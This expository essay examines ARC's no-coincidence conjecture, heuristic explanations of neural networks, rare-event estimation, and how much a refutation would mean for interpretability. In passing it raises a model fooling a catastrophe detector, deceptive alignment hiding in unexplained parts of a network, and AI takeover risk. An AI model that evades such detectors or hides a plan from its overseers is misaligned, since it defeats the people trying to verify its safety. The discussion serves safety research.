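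A specific, credible V would be worth more, even if nobody could prove that it works. The Alignment Research Center compares V to a proof checker. The advice π would be a heuristic argument written in a formal language that V interprets.

V has to accept every circuit that has the property, so the language would need to express every kind of structure that can produce that property. According to the Alignment Research Center's staff account, ARC has neither a complete list of these kinds nor a good way to encode them. A credible V would provide both for one property of one kind of circuit.

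V would still do much less than the heuristic estimator G, because it only accepts or rejects a circuit, while G returns a number. V's acceptance also can't be revised in light of new evidence. For example, V should accept circuits that ignore their first n bits and have no other visible structure, because about 37% of them have no hits. If someone runs one of these circuits and finds a hit, G could use that to set the probability of the property to 0, but V would still accept the circuit, because the same π still works. Heuristic arguments are supposed to be overridden by better ones, but the conjecture doesn't require this of V.

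### From a circuit to a trained network

ARC cares about the conjecture because trained networks also have a surprising property, a loss on the training data far lower than a random network's. But a result about circuits would not carry over easily to networks, partly because the conjecture requires only that some π exists for each circuit, even the worst one. A developer has to find π for a particular network, in about the time it takes to train it.

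Low loss also differs from having no hits because anyone can check a network's training loss by running the network, but when n is large, nobody can run a circuit on all 2²ⁿ relevant inputs to check that none gives a hit. If we replaced "no hits" with "low loss" in the conjecture, V could ignore π, measure the loss and accept if it was low. Random networks would fail this test and trained ones would pass, so the conjecture would be trivially true, which was one of the flaws in ARC's first formulation.

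The property "never produces a catastrophic output" is a closer match, since it also concerns every input. But V's acceptance would be poor evidence of safety, because about 63% of the circuits that ignore their first n bits have hits, and V would accept those too.

The requirement that V reject 99% of random circuits gives little protection either. In a network version of the conjecture, V could use the seed trick described earlier to accept every trained network, safe or not, and still reject 99% of random ones.

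Optimisation makes this worse. If some advice makes V wrongly accept 1% of random circuits, someone who draws 300 random circuits has a 95% chance of getting at least one that V wrongly accepts. Training searches far more effectively than random drawing, and the conjecture does not limit how often V is wrong about the circuits such a search would find. De Bona's procedure for reducing false alarms would not help, because it too concerns only random circuits.

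The last difference is the length of π. The conjecture allows any polynomial length, but for a large network the exponent determines whether π is practical. If a network has 10¹² parameters and the length of π is the square of that, π has 10²⁴ symbols. At one byte per symbol, it would fill a trillion one-terabyte drives.

Reading it would be as impractical as storing it. Running the network once takes roughly 2 × 10¹² operations, so developers could run it about 500 billion times in the time an estimator needs to read π once. With that many random inputs, they could measure a one-in-a-billion probability to within about 5% without any explanation. V's running time may also be any polynomial in the network's size. If it were the cube, V would take 10³⁶ steps, or about 32 billion years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second.

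The Alignment Research Center believes the conjecture probably still holds if π must be of quasi-linear length, meaning proportional to the circuit's size apart from logarithmic factors. If π had N log₂ N symbols for a network with N parameters, it would have about 4 × 10¹³ in this example. At one byte per symbol, that is 40 terabytes, which is manageable compared with the 2 terabytes the weights take up at two bytes each.

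The matching sampling principle is stricter and limits π to a constant multiple of the network's size. ARC wants this limit so that it can update π during training about as quickly as the weights. It also argues that an object with much more structure than its size would be an outrageous coincidence. This second reason is less secure, because in Christiano's own example, the Game of Life, an explanation can be longer than the rules it explains.

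### A proof of "train and explain"

The "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle avoids several of these problems. It requires an algorithm that finds π in time proportional to training, and it concerns averages, as loss does. When the budget is small, G's time limit also prevents G from reading a π much longer than the network. A proof could be non-constructive here too, but if someone proved this version for gradient descent on a standard architecture and gave the explaining algorithm explicitly, the result would be closer to a usable method than anything else ARC has conjectured.

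Developers could then run the explaining algorithm during training, attach a catastrophe detector to the model and use G to estimate how often the detector would fire. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visiting physicist's account, illustrates the accuracy they would want. Random testing might show that the risk per input is at most about 10⁻⁶, but a model that billions of people use for years might need a guarantee of about 10⁻³⁰. Like ARC, the physicist would reach that figure by multiplying the probabilities of independent conditions. The physicist compares this to engineers calculating why a bridge will stand instead of relying on the fact that bridges seldom fall.

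An estimator can match the accuracy of sampling without giving estimates of this kind. If a catastrophe has probability p, an estimator that always returns 0 has a squared error of p². The principle allows ε²p(1 − p), so returning 0 is accurate enough whenever p is below about ε². With a budget of a million runs, ε² is 10⁻⁶. G could therefore satisfy the principle by returning 0 for every probability below about one in a million, which includes all the probabilities that random testing cannot measure.

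ARC hopes for much more than this. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes a bolder conjecture that on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra compute than the best empirical method does. On random networks, Wu and colleagues produced estimates that were more accurate than guessing 0 for probabilities far too small to estimate by sampling. But a proof of "train and explain" as ARC has stated it would not show that such estimates are possible for trained networks.

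### Which tool needs which link

Rare-event estimation, anomaly detection and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) all require explanations, but their other requirements differ. The table is based on the assumption that ARC approaches ELK by looking at what caused an answer.

| Link | Rare-event estimation | Anomaly detection | ELK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of trained networks exist | Needed | Needed | Needed |
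| An algorithm finds them during training | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Accurate estimates of averages | Needed, for events too rare to sample | Needed, to check that π explains the trusted data | Needed, to check that π explains the trusted data |
| Inputs | A distribution that makes triggers possible | A trusted dataset | A trusted dataset |
| A catastrophe detector | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
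| A way to apply π to a single input | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| An account of "the same reason" | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| A way to pick out a hidden fact, such as whether the diamond is safe | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

Rare-event estimation has the fewest requirements, and the conjectures cover a larger share of them than of those for the other applications. It needs this little only if the model cannot fool the catastrophe detector. If the model can, ARC proposes adding an anomaly detector, and rare-event estimation would then also need a way to apply π to a single input and an account of what "the same reason" means.

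Neither conjecture covers the last three rows. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls picking out hidden facts the main philosophical difficulty, because nobody has a good definition of them. He says his ideas about this problem are far from complete.

A commenter there objects that a model's weights determine what it computes, but whether an action serves someone's purposes also depends on what that person meant and on the circumstances. That seems right, and it is why ARC's plan needs a separate function to score outcomes, which a proof of either conjecture would not provide.

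### From random networks to trained ones

ARC's completed results are mostly about random networks, and some cases remain unsolved even there. Wu and colleagues do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or on a network of fixed width as the permitted error shrinks towards zero. Their own method relies on wide layers.

ARC also lists random transformers as an open problem. Transformers use attention, which mixes information from different tokens in proportions that depend on the input. Cumulant propagation has an exact rule for multiplying by a fixed weight matrix, but that rule does not cover this mixing.

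Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, may be harder still. They can in principle carry out any computation, so a random one will occasionally contain interesting structure by chance. ARC makes a similar point about random computer programs. If an estimator's average error keeps shrinking as its budget grows, it must eventually get every program right, including the structured ones. Without advice, it probably has to search for that structure itself. ARC thinks solving random recurrent networks could be major progress towards the general principle.

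Wu and colleagues cite work by Fischer and colleagues, who trained small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. They used summary statistics of each class of images instead of passing individual images through the network. This suggests that mechanistic training can work with real data, but their implementation tracked only means and covariances, which would probably not be enough to estimate rare events.

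The most important test is on trained weights, and AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, is the obvious place for it. ARC would consider even matching sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo models a major research breakthrough. At the end of August 2026, Hilton still wrote in *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026) that this target can be surprisingly difficult to reach.

The 432-parameter network that ARC has posed as an open challenge has only 16 hidden neurons and applies its weights ten times in a row. Its ratio of depth to width is 40 times that of the networks in Phase 2 of ARC's public contest, so a method that needs wide layers is poorly suited to it. AlgZoo also includes small transformers, which would test whether a method can handle attention. It would not test a method on real data, because its tasks need only random numbers as inputs.

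A convincing result would need a single algorithm, fixed in advance, that matches sampling on average over networks trained from different random seeds. ARC has published five more networks with the same architecture that could be used for this. The algorithm should also work on another of AlgZoo's four task families, without a person studying each network first. If it used a training record to find π, it would also test "train and explain".

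Matolcsi set a similar standard in 2025. If ARC found one method that explained several networks doing different tasks, he would be extremely impressed and surprised, and would have some hope that it could extend to realistic models. An explanation of networks that do only one task would impress him too, but he would want to see the details before changing his mind about the wider plan.

Partial progress could still be useful even if the methods never worked on large language models. Wu and colleagues point to settings that people can specify formally, such as board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments. Suppose a robot in a simulator does something dangerous on one run in ten million. There is a 90% chance that a million training runs would never include the dangerous behavior, and ordinary training then could not teach the robot to avoid it. A mechanistic estimate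 could provide a training signal before the behavior ever occurs, though it would have to cover both the trained network and the simulator.

Such methods might benefit more than safety. Another commenter on *Returning to ARC* calls the work clearly dual-use, arguing that anyone who can greatly compress an explanation of how an AI system does something can probably build a more efficient system that does the same thing.

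### Three views of the programme's value

Hilton, Matolcsi and Christiano give very different assessments of ARC's programme, partly because they are judging different outcomes.

Hilton bases his case on the formal framework for heuristic arguments that he defended against Matolcsi, not on ARC's particular alignment plan. He treats rare-event estimation and anomaly detection as ways to test and refine the framework. If ARC builds the framework, he expects it to be useful for the same reasons that a complete reverse-engineering of a network would be, but he gives no probability that ARC will succeed in building it.

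A modest version of this benefit is already available, because researchers can use the matching sampling principle as a definition without proving it. A summary of Hilton's talk on low probability estimation suggests that the principle could offer a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability tied to practical value.

Matolcsi gives the ambitious plan about a 0% chance. He admits that this may sound overconfident, but says the stakes are so high that he would have been obliged to keep working on the plan if he had given it any higher chance. The figure is therefore better read as meaning that the chance is too low to act on than as a careful estimate. It also reflects the plan as he knew it when he left ARC in January 2025, before Christiano proposed a single explanation for the whole network.

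He does see a decent chance that the work will produce a useful empirical technique along the way, as interpretability research produced sparse autoencoders. Cumulant propagation is arguably one such technique, though so far it beats sampling only on random networks.

Christiano's figure of about 10% is the chance he gives ARC of doing three things: finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extending the methods to models trained on real-world data, and producing estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling cannot. The figure also depends on how soon broadly superhuman AI arrives, because ARC would have to do all three by his deadline.

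The 10% is consistent with his other odds. If, for illustration, the chance that explanations exist is 90% and the chance of finding them efficiently enough is 40%, the remaining requirements, including the deadline, would need a combined chance of about 28% to give 10% overall.

He regards ARC as a backup plan. In *Returning to ARC*, he guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If ARC succeeds, he expects the risk of AI takeover to fall by a lot. After accounting for the chance of failure and for smaller benefits along the way, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce that risk from 20% to 19.6%.

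His forecast that ARC might find out within 6 to 12 months applies only if the programme is going to fail. Counting from August 2026, that is between February and August 2027. He does not say what would convince him that it had failed. The 432-parameter network would be a reasonable test because it is so small that a lack of computing power could not explain why ARC's methods failed to match sampling.

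## What a refutation would mean for interpretability

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has said that if someone refuted the computational no-coincidence conjecture, it might "lose faith in our belief that neural networks are explainable" and change its research direction. In a footnote, ARC makes an exception for a conjecture that fails only because ARC worded it badly. How much a refutation should worry people who study neural networks therefore depends on why the conjecture fails.

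### Three kinds of refutation

The conjecture could be false for a reason unrelated to explanations. The network version that Dunbar and Aaronson printed is false for such a reason, an apparent slip in the number of inputs. Doubling that number removes the problem without showing whether networks are explainable. Interpretability researchers could ignore a refutation of ARC's statement if a similarly small change, such as a different set of gates, avoided it.

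A more serious refutation would show that for every verifier V, there are circuits without hits that no short advice can make V accept. It would rest on assumptions that most cryptographers accept, since a refutation without assumptions would prove NP ≠ coNP. Specific circuits proven to have no hits can't provide such a refutation, because each proof would serve as advice. But the Alignment Research Center points out in the comments on its post that a refutation could show that each V fails to accept some circuit without hits, without identifying the circuit.

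The post's author says that many theoretical computer scientists already think the conjecture is false. One reader says the informal principle is false too. The reader argues that some patterns in mathematics hold for a very long time before they break, and some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, so it would be an enormous coincidence if no case combined the two. ARC answers that a reason need not be a proof. The reader doubts that this helps, since most true statements about simple programs may have no explanation shorter than running the program. Hilton replies that the principle doesn't cover such facts, because few of them are surprising enough.

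A refutation of this kind would damage ARC's method most. ARC assumes the worst about anything it doesn't know, and *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* accepts that explanations can work in the worst case only if every possible behaviour has one. If some circuits had no explanation, ARC would have to argue that trained networks are not like those circuits. That is an empirical claim about future AI systems, and ARC chose its approach partly to avoid relying on such claims.

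The remaining possibility is that ordinary training produces a network with a regularity that nobody manages to explain, despite every attempt. This would be evidence rather than proof, since nobody can show that an explanation will never be found. It also isn't enough for a regularity to be unexplained today. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano notes that GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems at a high rate that nobody can predict by analysing how the model works. He contrasts this with mathematics and physics, where people have eventually understood essentially every such surprise. His examples include simulated billiard balls that favour one side of the table, and a search algorithm that works 99% of the time although a first analysis predicts 1%.

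Failure to explain a network would mean much more if the network were small, its task were formally defined, its training were fully recorded, and people with good methods had tried for years. ARC's trouble with a 432-parameter network does not meet that standard yet. A failure that did would matter more to interpretability than any theorem about circuits, because it would be about a trained network, which is what researchers are trying to understand.

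### From circuits to trained networks

ARC believes trained networks have explanations because it believes all surprising mathematical structure has an explanation. A refutation based on cryptography would remove that reason but would not show that networks lack explanations.

A general claim can be false and still hold for the cases people care about. For example, almost all million-digit numbers have no description much shorter than themselves, but the first million digits of π do, and so does any other number that a short program prints. The conjecture covers every possible circuit, including those that no feasible process would produce. A trained network, however, comes from a program that somebody ran, and developers can record each step.

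But a record such as a training program and its seed can serve as advice about a network without explaining anything it does. ARC needs "train and explain", which concerns averages over the networks that a particular training algorithm produces. It could therefore be true even if some circuits had no explanation, and it could be false even if every circuit had one. An obfuscated network has an explanation that nobody can find, which is a problem for ARC whether or not the conjecture is true.

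The consequences for interpretability would depend heavily on how common the unexplained circuits were. If they were a tiny minority of the circuits with the property, there would be no particular reason to expect training to produce something like them. If they were the majority, the outlook would be much worse. Training selects networks for surprisingly good performance, so if most ways of achieving it had no explanation, training would probably find one of those.

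Aaronson suspects that networks, by default, behave as they do for inscrutable reasons, which would be the worse case for interpretability. The small circuits ARC has examined are evidence against this, but nobody knows whether large ones would be. Training also doesn't draw networks at random, so what is typical of networks in general may not hold for trained ones.

One argument that networks can be explained does not depend on the conjecture, so a refutation would leave it intact. In the discussion under *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, Hilton points out that training builds networks in small, automated steps that follow mathematical principles. He thinks it quite possible that researchers can find explanations in a similar way. But this is only a hope about what an algorithm might do, and all the difficulties with finding explanations still apply.

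### Measuring how complete an explanation is

Researchers have two ways to measure how much of a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for. One uses proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which ARC supported, Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others trained a small transformer to find the largest number in a list. They then wrote several proofs, each establishing a minimum for the model's accuracy.

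The longest proof checks every possible input and gives the exact accuracy. If the task were to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, there would be about 17 million inputs to check. The shortest proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. The proofs in between use what the researchers know about the network's structure. The better they understand it, the higher the accuracy they can guarantee with a proof of a given length.

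The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't expect this to work for large networks, because a proof has to allow for every way in which the parts might interact. Suppose one neuron in an image network detects curves and passes its signal to a later neuron that does the same. Researchers normally accept this as an account of the later neuron, but a proof would also have to rule out the possibility that another neuron cancels the signal. A large network has far too many such possibilities to rule out, and allowing for all of them weakens the guarantee. In its own explanation of the small transformer, ARC estimates these effects instead of bounding them, and its figure is much closer to the true accuracy than those from the proofs.

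The other measure is surprise accounting, which counts surprise in bits and which ARC also used on its tiny trained networks. ARC's worked example is a circuit that feeds the same eight input bits into two halves and combines their outputs with an OR gate. The circuit looks random, but it outputs 1 on every input.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise remaining | Total |
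|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND gate in one half also matches an OR gate in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs is equally likely to give 0 or 1, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Knowing that an OR gate outputs 1 on three-quarters of random inputs reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, per input. Noticing the pattern in the NOT gates adds 15 bits to the explanation and removes barely more than that in surprise. Noticing the pattern in the AND and OR gates then adds only 7 more bits and removes all the remaining surprise. One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so one half always outputs 1.

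This example should make people cautious about judging partial explanations by their score. The explanation in the third row contains most of what a full account needs, but it scores almost the same as the single remark that the last gate is an OR gate.

For a reversible circuit with n = 20, the estimated chance of having no hits by luck corresponds to about 1.5 million bits of surprise. Choosing every gate and connection in ARC's recipe could account for only about 231,000 of those bits. A structural reason would have to account for the rest, and a counterexample to the conjecture would be a circuit for which no short advice could provide such a reason.

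Both measures would still work if the conjecture were false. A valid proof about a network would remain valid, and anyone could still add up the bits. But researchers would have to interpret an incomplete score differently. If every surprise has a reason, any surprise left over in an explanation means they have missed something. Without that principle, there might be nothing more to find. ARC already allows for a version of this when a network memorises facts, accepting a lookup table as a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total.

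### What human-readable interpretability could lose

Most interpretability research would lose very little from a refutation. If researchers claim that a neuron detects curves or that a group of neurons copies text, they can test the claim by changing those parts and watching the effect. The result doesn't depend on whether every other behaviour of the network has an explanation, let alone whether every circuit does.

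Researchers can claim to understand a network completely only if all of its behaviour has an explanation. To say that a model contains no hidden plan, they have to know that their account leaves out nothing relevant, which they can't know if some of the behaviour has no explanation. That would be a loss for safety, because deceptive alignment is dangerous when it is in the part of the model that nobody has explained. ARC has more at stake than most, since it wants to explain everything that contributes to a network's low loss. The Google DeepMind team that gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems has much less at stake.

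Complete understanding is a long way off in any case, so a refutation now would change the field's long-term prospects more than its current abilities. One participant in the discussion under *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* estimates that human-written explanations account for approximately 0% of a language model's performance, measured by the training compute needed to reach the same performance. ARC complains that ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding huge models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones.

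### A universal theory or modest assumptions

In 2024, the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob questioned whether ARC needed such a general theory. In a comment on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, he praised ARC's questions about when one can treat parts of a system as independent. But in ARC's diagram of its plan, every application is derived from a theory of heuristic explanations, and he saw no results that justified giving the theory this role. He compared this to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive all of physics from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Cellular automata can be interesting, and even useful to physicists, without being the foundation of physics.

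Vaintrob expects trained networks to have special features, such as approximate symmetries, that come from the world and from the way networks learn. He wants researchers to find these features in real systems and then develop mathematics to fit them. In one of his examples, an image network has to deal with the random texture of cat fur, so an explanation of the network must treat some aspects of that texture as independent noise. ARC had no proposal for which aspects, and Vaintrob thought a healthy field should at least have a guess.

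Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC began working on heuristic explanations, and he did not claim to have fully rebutted it. He listed four positions that ARC might defend, from the least to the most specific:

- Explanations should be mathematical instead of stories in words. He was comfortable defending this.
- They should also fit a measure such as surprise accounting. He found this quite promising.
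- They should be based loosely on assumptions of independence. This was a reasonable best guess, but ARC should not be too attached to it.
- They should satisfy detailed formal requirements like those in ARC's papers on heuristic estimators. This was probably too specific, and he thought ARC had spent too much time on it.

He defended the mathematical approach by arguing that interpretability had rarely beaten simple baselines at practical tasks, and that an AI system may use concepts people have no words for. Vaintrob thought the first point set too strict a standard, because by that measure Darwin would have deserved no credit until breeders used his ideas to improve crops. Vaintrob largely agreed with the second point, but did not think one could tell from it which mathematics to use.

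They also differed over how much to assume about future systems. ARC tries to assume as little as possible, because training might break any convenient assumption. Vaintrob replied that this is a problem mainly for exact assumptions, such as that some parameter equals zero. If two neurons have a correlation of exactly 0, almost any change to the network will make it nonzero, but a small change will usually leave it below 0.1. He argued that physicists have built deep theories on approximate assumptions that survive small changes and fail noticeably when they do fail.

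A refutation of the conjecture would strengthen Vaintrob's case considerably. If some circuits have no explanation, researchers have to specify which systems a theory of explanations covers, and that means assuming something about real networks. Hilton's first position could still be correct, since explanations of particular networks could be mathematical. But any safety guarantee would hold only as long as the assumption did, and developers would have to recheck the assumption for each new kind of model.

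Without a refutation, Hilton and Vaintrob disagree less than it first appears. Hilton's best guess was that ARC should look for concrete cases that test its intuitions, which he thought it was already doing to some extent. Vaintrob liked this approach. He has since withdrawn his strongest objection, that a single theory combining proof with statistical reasoning made no sense, but he still wants ARC to spend more time on particular systems and less on universal questions.

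### True for reasons that explain nothing

The conjecture could also be true without helping anyone explain a network. ARC has already seen this happen with an earlier version about triangles in random graphs. If there are three groups of 10,000 points each, and each pair of points from different groups is joined with probability 1/100, the expected number of triangles is a million, and the actual number will typically be within a few thousand of that. For groups of size n, ARC treated a count growing slightly faster than n^1.75 as an outrageous coincidence. When n is 10,000, n^1.75 is ten million.

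The verifier had to run in time proportional to the number of edges, since with more time it could count the triangles. ARC found that a suitable verifier exists, but for a relatively uninteresting reason. Such a verifier could use linear algebra. The advice assigns a positive or negative weight to each point in two of the groups. The verifier multiplies the weights at the two ends of each edge, adds up the products, and checks whether the total is larger than a random graph would allow. Any graph with that many triangles has weights that pass this test, but almost no random graph has such weights.

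One simple kind of pattern therefore covers every case, so we learn nothing about systems that can be surprising in many different ways. Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to permanents, which are very hard to compute exactly. ARC concluded that these settings were not rich enough and moved on to circuits.

The version for reversible circuits might have a similar weakness. Someone might find a clever sampling method that makes it trivial, or prove that NP = coNP. A seed given as advice would also satisfy V without explaining anything. Surprise accounting can reveal this, but V's output can't. For a circuit with n = 20, a 1,000-bit seed adds 1,000 bits to the total, and the original 1.5 million bits of surprise remain unless someone also knows why the generator always produces circuits without hits.
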